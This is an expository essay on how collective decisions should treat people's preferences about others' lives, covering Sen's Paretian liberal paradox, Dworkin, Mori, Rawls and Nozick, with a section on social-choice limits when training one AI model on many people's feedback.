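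Excluding malicious preferences may not help the playgoers. If all 20 objectors sincerely want to save their neighbours from corruption, none of them is malicious and the pool still wins by 50 to 40. If 15 of them act from spite, the pool's total drops to 35 and the theatre wins. The planner therefore has to know people's motives, which people may not know themselves. Harsanyi also wanted to count what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, so the objection of someone who wrongly believed that plays cause crime might not count either. He later endorsed Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences.

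The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences", the title of a chapter first published in 1986 and included in his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. According to Chang, Goodin's idea is that the reasons for a filter can come from the procedure itself. A town that adds up its residents' wants because it respects them all has a reason to reject wants that deny some of them that respect, and it needs no theory of which lives are best. The book argues more generally that utilitarianism suits public officials better than private people. If officials filtered the wants they add up, Ruth would still be free to care about the pigs and to say so.

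Chang excludes external preferences as Dworkin does, but for a different reason. Dworkin's claim that rival theories contradict utilitarianism would exclude the convictions of a thoughtful egalitarian who is not a utilitarian, but not plain favouritism, because a man who takes more pleasure in the success of people like himself is not asserting a theory. Chang appeals instead to an impartial observer, who would refuse to consider any interest that consists in unequal concern for others. Chang's view is no longer strictly utilitarian, since it matters where satisfaction comes from, but it still judges policies by their consequences. Chang also lets external preferences count where everyone prefers the same outcome, to avoid a conflict between liberty and unanimity that Sen identified in 1970.

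### Benevolence and the wish to end slavery

Leaving out external preferences means leaving out kindness, which looks perverse. With impartial kindness, though, the loss is smaller than it appears. In the formula from earlier, suppose that each of n people cares about everyone else's personal satisfaction at a fixed rate a:

uᵢ = sᵢ + a × (the sum of everyone else's s)

Adding up all the utilities gives

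total = (1 + a(n − 1)) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

If everyone cares equally about everyone else, each person's own satisfaction gets the same multiplier, so the same policy does best whether or not their kindness is counted. Kindness changes the result only when people care more about some than about others. In the garden example, 50 people each care about Sarah's satisfaction at a rate of 0.02, which gives her a weight of 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2, while Tom's stays at 1. If both needed the same hospital bed, counting benevolence would put Tom at a disadvantage because he has no friends.

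The formula doesn't cover people who care about how equally goods are shared, and economists disagree about how to treat these preferences. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Marc Fleurbaey's account of the standard practice, which ignores altruism and jealousy so that nobody's share depends on who wishes them well. Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness object that economists claim to respect people's preferences, and so should not assume that people care only about their own consumption. Manski also wants to count preferences about distribution, while recognising that some people's preferences favour discrimination.

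Manski proves that, under certain assumptions, people who care about equality make the same choices for themselves as selfish people would. One assumption is that each person's choice has a negligible effect on everyone else. Those who care about equality might still give up some of their own prosperity for it if they were in charge of policy. A planner who learned what people want from what they buy would therefore unintentionally leave out their wish for equality.

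It is also hard to know what to count. Two residents who both ask for "equity" may want opposite policies. If a drug works better in one group of patients than in another, one resident may want both groups treated at the same rate, while the other wants different rates so that the groups end up equally healthy.

Slavery is the harder case, because the abolitionist's preference is external, yet few people would dismiss it as meddling. Suppose 95 free people each gain 3 from the labour of five enslaved people, who each lose 50. On personal preferences alone, slavery is kept by 285 to 250. If 40 of the free people also want it abolished, with a strength of 1 each, it is abolished by 290 to 285, but only if their external preferences count.

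But if only 30 people abhor slavery, it survives by 285 to 280 even when their abhorrence is counted. A planner who counts external preferences must also count those of people who think slavery is the natural order. Neither method gives the right answer for the right reason, which is that nobody may own another person, whatever the totals. This supports Hart's view that the most important liberties need a defence that does not depend on how preferences are distributed. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave such a defence for a narrower class of cases, arguing that laws enforcing other people's moral preferences strip their victims of autonomy.

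Hart pointed out that the disinterested preferences of heterosexual liberals probably tipped the balance when Parliament liberalised the law on homosexuality in 1967, and asked how anyone could call it unfair to count them. Dworkin replied that the liberals had appealed to justice, not to their own numbers, and that their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed, although Parliament would not then have changed the law. He did not object to people voting for what they think is right. He noted that without such votes, a democracy could not provide foreign aid or conserve anything for later generations.

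### Personal preferences with external roots

Many wishes about one's own life depend on views about other people's. Dworkin wanted to exclude some of these wishes as well. In Chang's example, environmentalists enjoy recycling only because of their moral convictions. A planner who ignores that enjoyment sees effort with too little benefit and has a reason to discourage recycling. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two legal scholars whom Chang cites, describe a singer who would not perform for the fee alone but does so for the pleasure of pleasing an audience. A planner who ignored that pleasure would conclude that the singer should not perform.

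Chang's remedy is to count wishes about one's own life wherever they come from. This works well for the recycler and the singer, but less well for Dworkin's white student who wants white classmates. The student can describe this as a wish about their own day at school, and the planner would then count the same contempt that had been excluded as an external preference.

In discussing public displays of pornography, Dworkin later offered a more practical rule for mixed motives. Some people object because they condemn those who buy it, and others because of the attitudes to sex they want for themselves and their children. It would be unfair to the second group to ignore all these objections, and unfair to the buyers to count them all. His compromise would allow a restriction that may rest partly on condemnation, as long as it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even in their own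 eyes.

A town could therefore confine pornography shops to one district, if customers had to travel no further than people do for stereo equipment or diamonds. But it could not forbid the shops to mail their goods in plain wrappers, because the only purpose of such a rule would be to embarrass customers. It also could not stop the shops from selling umbrellas, which give a shy customer something else to carry out.

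The same rule handles the white student's case better than Chang's rule does. Exclusion from law school is serious damage, so a preference that is probably mixed with contempt cannot justify it. But the rule requires officials to decide which damage is serious, and Dworkin admitted that reasonable officials would disagree.

### Convictions as reasons

Weighing a moral conviction at all seems odd, whether one gives it full weight or none. The 20 objectors believe that plays corrupt people, and like Ruth's claim about the pigs, this belief gets no truer when more people share it. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, found it "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to treat Barry's judgment about social welfare as an input to the utilitarian's own judgment. Barry wanted the utilitarian to consider whether his judgment was right. Kaplow and Shavell instead count beliefs about fairness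 as "tastes for fairness", on a par with other tastes.

This objection to counting convictions also suggests how a town could exclude them from the count without ignoring the people who hold them. The council could leave the objectors out of the sum, so that the theatre leads by 40 to 30, and then invite them to explain what is wrong with plays. If they show that the theatre exploits child actors, that is a reason against building it, and it is equally good whether one objector gives it or 20 do. If they can add only that they feel strongly, the council has no reason to change its mind.

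Dworkin said that political convictions belong in the argument over what justice requires and should not figure as "data" in a collective decision. Excluding them as data does not silence people with principles, as some complain, because those people keep their votes and their right to persuade others. They lose only the claim that the town should do something simply because they want it.

One obvious difficulty is that whoever judges the reasons will have convictions of their own. If half the council thinks that plays corrupt people and half disagrees, argument may not settle the matter, and the council will have to vote, which means counting convictions. Still, people can accept a vote as a fair way to end a dispute without thinking that it shows who was right, and the losers can reopen the question with a better argument. A planner who adds up the convictions treats the total as the correct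 answer, and the losers can change it only by changing how many people want each outcome.

Treating convictions as reasons also leaves open which reasons a government may act on. Many liberals think it should not act on the claim that one way of life is better than another, even if the claim is true. Ruth's case does not depend on such a claim, because it concerns harm to the pigs. Her wish counts as one among many or not at all if the council adds up preferences, but if it weighs reasons, she could win without allies by showing that the pigs suffer and that their suffering matters.

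## Why respect for liberty can clash with what everyone prefers

A town that refuses to add up its residents' convictions could still try to follow two much weaker rules. The first is to leave each resident at least one private matter to settle alone. The second, which economists call the Pareto principle, is never to choose an outcome when everyone prefers another. Neither rule requires weighing Ruth's wishes against Daniel's. But Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of collective choice can always follow both.

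### One book and two readers

The theorem is about methods that start from everyone's ranking of the possible outcomes and pick a best outcome. Sen put three conditions on such a method:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The method gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
- **Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers x to y, the method does not pick y when x is available.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people have a personal sphere, meaning matters over which their own choice is final. Each sphere contains at least one pair of outcomes. If its owner prefers x to y, the method does not pick y when x is available.

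The liberalism condition is modest. In Sen's example, if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls to be white. Yet no method meets all three conditions.

To prove this, it is enough to find one set of rankings for which the conditions collide. Sen imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people who might read it:

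| | The prude's ranking | The lewd reader's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Worst | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book than let it corrupt someone else. The lewd reader would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the thought of the prude reading it even more. The conditions now exclude the outcomes one by one:

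1. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's own business. He prefers that nobody does, so the method can't pick "the prude reads it".
2. Whether the lewd reader reads it or nobody does is the lewd reader's own business. He prefers to read it, so the method can't pick "nobody reads it".
3. Both of them prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reader reading it, so by the Pareto principle the method can't pick "the lewd reader reads it".

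Nobody reading the book ranks above the prude reading it, which ranks above the lewd reader reading it, which ranks above nobody reading it. Society's preferences therefore form a circle, so every outcome ranks below another and none remains.

Both spheres in this example include the outcome where nobody reads, but the proof does not depend on this overlap. Suppose person 1 decides between w and x, and person 2 decides between y and z. From best to worst, person 1 ranks the four outcomes z, w, x, y, and person 2 ranks them x, y, z, w. Then w beats x by person 1's right, x beats y because both prefer it, y beats z by person 2's right, and z beats w because both prefer it. Every outcome is still beaten by another if more people are added, as long as each of them has one of these two rankings.

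### How external preferences cause the contradiction

Some numbers make the source of the trouble visible. Suppose that reading the book costs the prude 1 unit of utility, and that the lewd reader's reading it bothers him by 2. The lewd reader gets 1 from reading it and 2 from knowing that the prude has to. In each sum below, the personal part comes before the external part:

| Outcome | The prude | The lewd reader |
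|---|---|---|
| The prude reads it | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| The lewd reader reads it | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 |

If we count only the personal parts of their preferences, both people do better when the lewd reader has the book than when the prude has it, so the contradiction disappears and the lewd reader gets the book. Their agreement that the prude should read it instead comes entirely from their wishes about each other and goes against both their interests. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) formally separates interests from preferences by giving each person a ranking for each. A planner who added up everything in the table would give the book to the prude, who doesn't want to read it, because the total is 1 if the prude reads it, 0 if nobody does and −1 if the lewd reader does.

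Ruth and Daniel can get into the same position. Suppose Daniel has switched to pork grown from cells, so no pig suffers, but Ruth objects even to that. Daniel wants Ruth herself to go to church. Each would lose 1 by giving way and gain 2 if the other gave way. If both gave way, each would be better off by 1, so both prefer that to the present. But Daniel has a right to eat his pork even if Ruth goes to church, and Ruth has a right to stay at home. If both use their rights, nothing changes. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each person makes the choice that is better for them whatever the other does, and both end up with less than they could have had.

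The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that a stronger kind of liberalism contradicts itself even without the Pareto principle. This version lets each person decide between any two outcomes that differ only in that person's own private matter. For example, two neighbours can each paint their walls pink or white. She wants her walls to match his, and he wants his to differ from hers. If both houses are white, he has the right to choose pink for his. She then has the right to choose pink for hers, he to return to white, and she to do the same, which brings them back to two white houses. Each of the four combinations is therefore rejected in favour of another.

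Their preferences cannot be separated into a personal part and an external part, because the colour she wants depends on the colour he has. If each liked a particular colour regardless of what the other did, both could have the colour they liked, and Gibbard's circle would not arise. Sen's circle is harder to avoid, because the preferences of the prude and the lewd reader can be separated into these two parts.

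### Ways out and what they cost

Three rankings form a circle. The prude's right ranks nobody reading the book above the prude reading it, the lewd reader's right ranks the lewd reader reading it above nobody reading it, and the Pareto principle ranks the prude reading it above the lewd reader reading it. Each solution drops at least one of these rankings, and which one it drops affects who gets the book.

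| Way out | Link that breaks | Who reads the book |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out external preferences | Pareto | The lewd reader |
| Weaken the Pareto principle | Pareto | The lewd reader |
| Let people waive their rights | The prude's right | The prude |
| Honour rights only where nobody objects | Both rights | The prude or nobody |
| Treat rights as permissions to act | Both rights, since they no longer rank outcomes | Whoever reaches it first |

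One way out of Sen's paradox is to assume that people have no preferences about how others live, but a guarantee of liberty that relies on this assumption does little to protect people whose neighbours do have such preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends the paradox to the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. This way out is harder to use there, which makes sense, because someone whose neighbours could interfere but happen to be tolerant isn't free in Pettit's sense.

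One could instead allow people any preferences but refuse to count some of them, as Dworkin did. Sen later proposed a milder filter, which *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes. It relies on a "liberal individual", who wants society to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with what other people want in their own private matters. If the lewd reader is such a person, he insists on his own right to read the book and respects the prude's right to avoid it, so he withdraws his wish that the prude read it instead. The preferences that count are then no longer unanimous, so the Pareto principle doesn't require that the prude read the book. One liberal individual is enough in this case, but there may not be one. Even if there is, both people still prefer that the prude read the book, and society refuses them that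 outcome.

**Weakening the Pareto principle.** Sen's conclusion, which Chang quotes, was "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule", though Sen admitted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. Faced with similar conflicts, Kaplow and Shavell would give up the rights instead. They argue that anyone who gives weight to fairness or rights, beyond their effect on people's utilities, must sometimes favour rules that make everybody worse off.

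Kaplow and Shavell's argument depends on what "worse off" means. If the lewd reader gets the book, the two readers are worse off only in that both would have preferred a different outcome. The prude has avoided a book he hates, and the lewd reader has enjoyed one he likes. Mori raises a similar doubt about a wealthy person who supports higher taxes on the rich for the sake of fairness. That person gets the policy they prefer but has less to spend, and it isn't obvious that society should call them better off. In such cases, rejecting a unanimous preference seems less heartless than Kaplow and Shavell suggest.

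**Waiving or limiting rights.** Gibbard proposed that people should give up a right when using it would backfire. If the prude refuses to read the book, the lewd reader will exercise his own right to read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. So the prude waives his right and reads the book. This keeps the Pareto principle, but the prude reads a book he detests because of what somebody else would otherwise do. A contract to trade rights could lead to the same result, though Gotoh and colleagues deny that this is a libertarian solution.

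Chang also favours rights that people can give up. In Chang's theory the Pareto principle comes first, and rights and other principles of fairness matter only where people's preferences conflict. A right therefore protects only someone who wants to invoke it. The resulting ranking of outcomes is complete and never runs in a circle, but it violates other conditions that theorists sometimes impose, which Chang thinks are too strict.

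Two of Sen's early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, limited rights much more drastically. They saw no general presumption in favour of a person's freedom to make choices that affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this protects a person's freedom only while nobody else objects. Problems of liberalism typically arise when someone wants to read a book that others think should go unread. If their disapproval is enough to remove the freedom, liberalism is an "empty box", because it adds nothing to the Pareto principle. On Hillinger and Lapham's view, Ruth's dislike of Daniel's eating pork would end his right to eat it.

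**Treating rights as permissions.** Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that rights fix some features of the world, rather than rank outcomes, and that society chooses only among what remains. Robert Sugden and others later used game theory to develop this idea, defining a right as a person's freedom to choose among certain actions and the outcome as whatever results from everybody's choices. If the prude reaches the book first, he reads it to keep it from the lewd reader. If the lewd reader reaches it first, he reads it himself because he knows that the prude would never pick it up. Neither has to claim that the outcome is best for society. Gibbard's neighbours can also keep repainting their walls forever without violating anyone's rights.

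This seems closest to what most people mean by a right, but it can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Ruth and Daniel would each use their freedom to carry on as before, although both would prefer that they both gave way. Gotoh and colleagues note that the game theorists never claimed to have removed Sen's contradiction, and that papers from 1996 and 1997 found several versions of it for rights of this kind.

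Society also has to decide which permissions to grant. Gotoh and colleagues contrast the colour of a person's shirt, which nobody disputes is private, with smoking in a shared room. Society could give the smoker a right to smoke or the non-smoker a right to clean air, and calling either one a permission does not help to choose between them. In 1976 the economist Farrell proposed that choices between outcomes that differ only in someone's private affairs should not count as social choices, but he admitted that people would fight politically over which affairs to treat as private. Gotoh and colleagues have people rank outcomes together with the procedures that lead to them, and work out when society can use those rankings to assign rights. A person with strong external preferences could still favour a procedure that gives the neighbours fewer rights.

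### If society defers to each person

Mori starts from a demanding version of liberalism and works out what it implies for all of society's choices. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each person compares risky prospects by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Society does the same.
- Each person's utility splits into a personal part sᵢ and an external part oᵢ, as in the formula from earlier.
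- Any combination of individual outcomes is possible.
- Society respects individual sovereignty. If two prospects differ only in what happens to person i, society ranks them as i does.

It follows that society's utility must have the form

u₀(x) = a₁s₁(x₁) + a₂s₂(x₂) + … + aₙsₙ(xₙ)

where every weight aᵢ is positive. External preferences can influence the weights and nothing else. This is a surprisingly strong result, because sovereignty directly concerns only choices that affect one person, while the formula also governs choices that affect millions.

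The proof has three steps:

1. Take two prospects that give person i the same chances, and everyone else the same chances, but combine them differently. Since i's utility splits, i is indifferent between them. Society defers to i, so it is indifferent too, and its own utility must therefore split into a part about i and a part about everyone else.
2. The same holds for every person. Start from any outcome and change one person's entry at a time. Each change adds an amount that depends only on that entry, so society's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each person.
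3. Hold everyone else's outcome fixed and vary i's. Society must rank every gamble over i's outcomes as sᵢ does. Two expected-utility scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and the size of their units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Society's term for i is therefore aᵢsᵢ plus a constant, and oᵢ has dropped out.

The theorem also holds when some combinations are impossible, as long as one can get from any outcome to any other by changing one person's entry at a time. Sen's example meets this condition because one can switch readers by going through the outcome where nobody reads the book. With the numbers used earlier, society's utility is −a₁ if the prude reads it, 0 if nobody does, and a₂ if the lewd reader does. The lewd reader should therefore have the book whatever the weights, although both people prefer that the prude read it. Mori accepts this result and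 gives up the Pareto principle.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Mori suggests taking them from people's concern for one another, which requires the stronger assumption that everybody gives some positive weight to everybody else's personal satisfaction. Each person then has a view about how much one person's gain matters compared with another's. The social weights come from the geometric mean of these views, which for three people is the cube root of their product.

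Mori's example with three people shows that these weights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when everybody is kind. Person 1 cares equally about all three. Person 2 gives person 3 only an eighth of the weight that the others get, and person 3 does the same to person 2. Society's weight on person 2 is therefore the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/8, which is 1/2, and the same goes for person 3. Now consider a policy that lowers person 1's personal satisfaction by 1 and raises each of the others' by 0.95:

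| Whose utility | Formula | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ | +0.90 |
| Person 2 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃/8 | +0.07 |
| Person 3 | s₁ + s₂/8 + s₃ | +0.07 |
| Society | s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/2 | −0.05 |

All three people want the policy, including the one who gives something up for it, yet society rejects it. This is harder to defend than refusing to make a prude read a novel. The averaging causes the problem here. Adding the three utilities instead would give the personal terms weights of 3, 2.125 and 2.125, and a society with those weights would respect sovereignty and still accept the policy. In the book case, no choice of weights would resolve the conflict.

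The weights also bring back some of what sovereignty was supposed to exclude. Mori acknowledges that people could give less weight to others because of their race or class, and that someone with many friends could count for more than someone with none. Mori suggests that if real political systems work roughly like this, that is a reason to let courts and constitutions protect people from prejudice.

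Sovereignty never requires society to defer to anybody when one person's outcome can't change without changing someone else's. In the earlier case of three people with exactly three houses, nobody can move alone. Marriage is similar, because changing one person's partner changes the partner's outcome too. With a spare house, someone can move alone, so the theorem applies again.

People may also disagree about whether only one person's outcome is at stake. In one of Mori's examples, adapted here to gardens, two plans hand out gardens depending on the weather. Under the first, Ruth and Daniel each get a garden in a wet year, only Ruth gets one in a mild year, and neither does in a dry year. Under the second, neither gets a garden in a wet year, only Daniel gets one in a mild year, and both do in a dry year. Ruth thinks that a wet year has a chance of a half, and that mild and dry years each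 have a chance of a quarter. She therefore thinks Daniel has an even chance of a garden under either plan, while her own chance is three quarters under the first and one quarter under the second. She concludes that only her own garden is at stake and prefers the first plan. Daniel thinks a dry year has a chance of a half, and by the same reasoning he concludes that only his own garden is at stake and prefers the second. Society can't defer to both, so Mori limits deference to prospects whose odds everybody agrees on.

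### If society defers to unanimity

Keeping the Pareto principle leads to nearly the opposite result. *The Ethical Mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio, 2025) also divides each person's utility into a part about their own consumption and an external part about how consumption is spread across society. As Mori summarises the result, if society's welfare rises whenever anybody's utility rises, the external parts determine almost everything about society's welfare. If people are paternalistic about others' choices, society must be too, and if they dislike inequality among strangers, that dislike tightly limits how much inequality society can accept.

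Adding up utilities suggests why, although their result also covers many other ways of combining them. How each person lives counts once in their own personal term and again in everyone else's external terms. If eating pork is worth 10 to Daniel and costs each of the other 10,000 people in his town 0.01 in utility, their total loss of 100 outweighs his gain of 10. A large enough majority outweighed the minority in the same way in Chang's expulsion case.

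Mori presents the two results as complements. A society mostly ignores what people want for others if it respects sovereignty, and what they want for themselves if it respects the Pareto principle. Economists who in practice ignore external preferences never face this choice. Abundance would probably make it harder to avoid, because people would have fewer unmet wants of their own to weigh against their preferences about how others live.

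Mori points out that the theorem could also be a reason to reject sovereignty. Governments often have rules that override people's choices in matters that affect only themselves, such as saving for retirement, gambling and drug use. Anyone who approves of some of these rules already thinks that sovereignty should have exceptions. Still, giving up the Pareto principle in a case like Sen's seems a smaller loss than giving up sovereignty, because nobody's own life goes worse as a result.

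### One AI model trained by many people

Developers of AI language models face a version of the problem when they train one model on many people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) treats these people as voters and applies two impossibility theorems to them.

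Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Suppose the method must work for all possible rankings, obey the Pareto principle, avoid circles, and compare any two options without regard to what people think of a third. Then it must always follow the preferences of one person, whatever everyone else wants. Mishra's paper gives an example in which majority voting produces a circle. 30% of voters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. So 55% prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

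Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only people's rankings. A method that also compares how strongly people feel can avoid its result, as Mori's weighted sum does, though somebody has to choose the weights. Sen's theorem still holds when a method counts strength of feeling, because any numbers that fit the rankings of the prude and the lewd reader lead to the same contradiction.

Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic method that obeys the Pareto principle can guarantee respect for at most one person's private preferences. Mishra's example, about statements on a political party, does not produce a circle, because the two people disagree about two of the statements and the Pareto principle does not apply there. Sen's own rankings do produce one. If the prude and the lewd reader shared a model that could give the text of the novel to one of them or to neither, the same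 three steps would exclude every policy it could follow.

The result assumes that people could rank the options in any way, that the method makes a single choice for everyone, and that some options differ only in a matter private to one person. The last assumption fits poorly with a model that gives every user the same answers. Mishra's example of a private preference is a student who does not want to encounter language they consider racist. Changing the model's answers for this student would change them for everyone, so no choice about the answers is private to one person.

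Mishra also infers that any AI agent trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem does not support that, because it shows that each method fails for some possible set of rankings, and a model's actual users may not have those rankings. For example, if none of them minded what the others read, Sen's circle would not arise.

Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rules they use and build models for particular groups of users instead of one for everyone. Giving each person a separate assistant goes further. The lewd reader's assistant could supply the novel while the prude's left it out, and each answer would change only one person's outcome. This is another form of the permissions approach, and no one has to rank the results for society as a whole. It solves only part of the problem, because the prude would still want to control what the other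 assistant supplies, and both would still prefer that the prude read the book instead of the lewd reader. An assistant shared by a group also leaves the original problem unsolved among its members.

Later work replaces individual rankings with the moral judgments of groups. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) model each group as judging every possible action in a given context to be acceptable or unacceptable. They argue that when groups disagree, no single policy can satisfy all of them, and that more data or larger models will not help. This argument works only when no action is acceptable to every group. Otherwise, a model could choose an action they all accept, even if they disagree about others.

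Habib and colleagues also show how a compromise can fail everyone. Suppose there are N groups, each with one favourite action that it values at 1, and each values every other group's favourite at only ε. A model that picks among the N favourites at random gives each group an expected value of

ε + (1 − ε)/N

If ε is 0.1 and every group needs at least 0.4 to be satisfied, the model can satisfy three groups by giving each exactly 0.4. With a fourth group, each gets 0.325 and none is satisfied. Habib and colleagues propose recording which answers each group would accept or veto, testing how models treat minorities, and sending some questions to models built for particular groups.

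Giving each group a separate model can satisfy all of them if each cares only about the answers its own members get. It doesn't resolve the disagreement if they also care about the answers other groups get.

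## What liberal neutrality promises and the main objections to it

Liberals have long held that people who care how others live may keep their preferences and try to persuade their neighbours, but may not use the law against a way of life merely because they think it inferior. This view combines the harm principle and liberal neutrality, which people often confuse.

### Two principles

The harm principle comes from *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In the first chapter, Mill asks how much power society may rightly hold over an individual. He answers that society may compel an adult only "to prevent harm to others", not for the adult's own good. Mill meant this to restrain public opinion as well as the law, because neighbours can punish people too.

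Mill did not want people to stop caring about one another's conduct. In the fourth chapter, *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, he asks for much more effort to promote other people's good, but by persuasion and not by "whips and scourges". He also discusses a case close to Daniel's. Suppose most people in a Muslim country find pork disgusting and want to ban it. Mill thought the only sound objection to the ban was that the public has no business with personal tastes. He denied that a person's attachment to an opinion is on a par with someone else's offence at it, just as a thief's desire for a purse is not on a par with the owner's desire to keep it. (Mill's objectors think pork unclean. They are not speaking for the pigs, as Ruth is.)

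Liberal neutrality is a principle about reasons. It holds that public power should not be justified by the superiority of one way of life over another. It applies to everything a government does, including grants and ceremonies, while the harm principle applies only to compulsion. The two can therefore disagree:

| Policy and the reason for it | Harm principle | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Bars must be quiet after midnight so that neighbours can sleep | Permits it | Permits it |
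| Adults must wear seat belts so that they escape injury | Forbids it | Permits it |
| The town pays for opera because opera is a finer pleasure than football | Permits it, leaving aside the taxes | Forbids it |
| Nobody may read pornography at home because it degrades the reader | Forbids it | Forbids it |

The seat belt law is neutral because people want to avoid injury whatever kind of life they lead.

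A policy has a neutral justification if the case for it doesn't rank ways of life. It has neutral effects if it leaves every way of life as easy to follow, and as attractive to newcomers, as it was before. Suppose a town closes its shops on Sundays. The justification isn't neutral if the council's reason is that God commands rest, but it is neutral if the reason is that most workers already have Sunday free and want to spend it with their families. Even then, the rule suits a church better than a synagogue. Letting the shops open wouldn't have neutral effects either, since some churchgoers would go shopping. Almost nothing a government does has neutral effects, so liberals usually promise only neutral justification.

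That promise is easier to fake, because a council that wants to fill the church can defend a Sunday closing law as protecting rest and family time. One test is whether the law fits its stated purpose. If the council only cares about rest, it should let a Jewish shopkeeper close on Saturday and open on Sunday.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for a form of neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). It runs roughly as follows:

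1. Free people who reason carefully still arrive at different religions and philosophies. The evidence is complex, and people weigh it differently because they have lived different lives.
2. Disagreement of this kind does not show that anyone is stupid or wicked.
3. Law is coercive, and in a democracy citizens impose it on one another as equals.
4. Equals owe one another reasons that each could reasonably accept, at least on constitutional questions and matters of basic justice.
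5. Others can reasonably reject the claim that one religion or way of life is best.
6. So citizens should not rest their basic laws on that claim.

Liberal neutrality does not imply that all ways of life are equally good. Daniel may be right about God, but Ruth can reasonably reject his belief, so it cannot justify a law that compels her.

In an earlier book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own religion, sex or wealth. He thought they would not risk their freedom of worship on the chance that they belonged to the majority. He gave no weight to the pleasure people take in others having less liberty, just as Harsanyi gave none to hostile preferences.

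One objection is that people also disagree reasonably about justice, so if disagreement rules out Daniel's theology, it may also rule out Rawls's own idea of fairness. Rawls's defenders reply that people who argue about justice are at least trying to answer the same question, namely what fair cooperation among equals requires, while people who argue about religion may not share even a question. This reply works fairly well for taxes but not for the pigs, because Ruth and Daniel disagree about who is owed justice. Rawls left the treatment of animals outside his theory.

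Much of the argument also depends on the word "reasonable." For Rawls, a reasonable person is willing to live on fair terms with people who disagree. Someone determined to impose the true faith on everyone is unreasonable by definition, so their refusal to accept Rawls's principles doesn't count against those principles. Rawls therefore gives people with the most demanding external preferences little reason to agree with him, although he explains why others may refuse their demands.

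### Nozick's framework and what leaving requires

Nozick's answer, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), was to let people sort themselves into communities. Anyone may found a community, join one that will accept them, or leave the one they are in. The framework is libertarian, but a community within it may ban pork, require worship or abolish private property, so long as it does not force anyone to join or stay.

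Nozick distinguished three attitudes that people with a vision of the good society might take. An imperialistic utopian would force everyone into one pattern of life, a missionary utopian would try to persuade everyone to adopt it, and an existential utopian only wants the pattern to exist somewhere. His framework allows missionary and existential utopians and excludes only imperialistic ones.

Nozick also explained why a village may forbid some behavior that a nation must allow. People in a small community cannot avoid one another, so everyone would have to see a nudist who walked down the only street. In a nation, people know that nonconformists exist but need not meet them. That knowledge may upset them, but Nozick denied that it harms them or violates their rights.

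The arrangement relies on exit, the ability to leave a community for another or to found a new one. Besides legal permission to leave, people need a place that will admit them, something to live on, some idea of what life elsewhere is like, and someone to stop the community from holding or punishing them.

Property can be the hardest of these. Hutterites, who hold all goods in common, expelled several members of a Manitoba colony for joining another church. The former members asked for a share of the colony's assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused. They were free to change their religion, but doing so meant losing everything they had worked for. Abundance would help such people a great deal if anyone who left a community could count on a house and an income.

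### The containment argument

Neutrality and exit together suggest that external preferences need not cause serious conflict:

1. Each person has a personal sphere.
2. What happens inside it harms no one else.
3. People who dislike a way of life can live apart from those who follow it.
4. Abundance makes living apart cheap.
5. So a fair and peaceful society need not satisfy anyone's external preferences.

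The containment argument is about what people can demand, and they may still be discontented with the result. If Ruth moves away, her utility stays at 10, though it would rise to 13 if Daniel gave up his pigs. The argument implies only that she has no claim to the extra 3.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), an essay on how people should treat AIs whose values differ from their own, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls wishes like this "meddling preferences". They concern what someone else does within a space that properly belongs to that other person. Carlsmith rejects preference utilitarianism, the version of utilitarianism that Dworkin discussed, because of how it handles the preferences of merely possible people, agents who want only paperclips and, above all, sadists. Chang's expulsion case raises the same problem. Carlsmith would still give other agents' wishes some weight in themselves,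 so that a being's wish not to be killed is a reason not to kill it.

Carlsmith makes another argument for tolerance in the essay. The more differences in values people treat as grounds for violence, the more they must choose between constant violence and a world where everyone has the same values.

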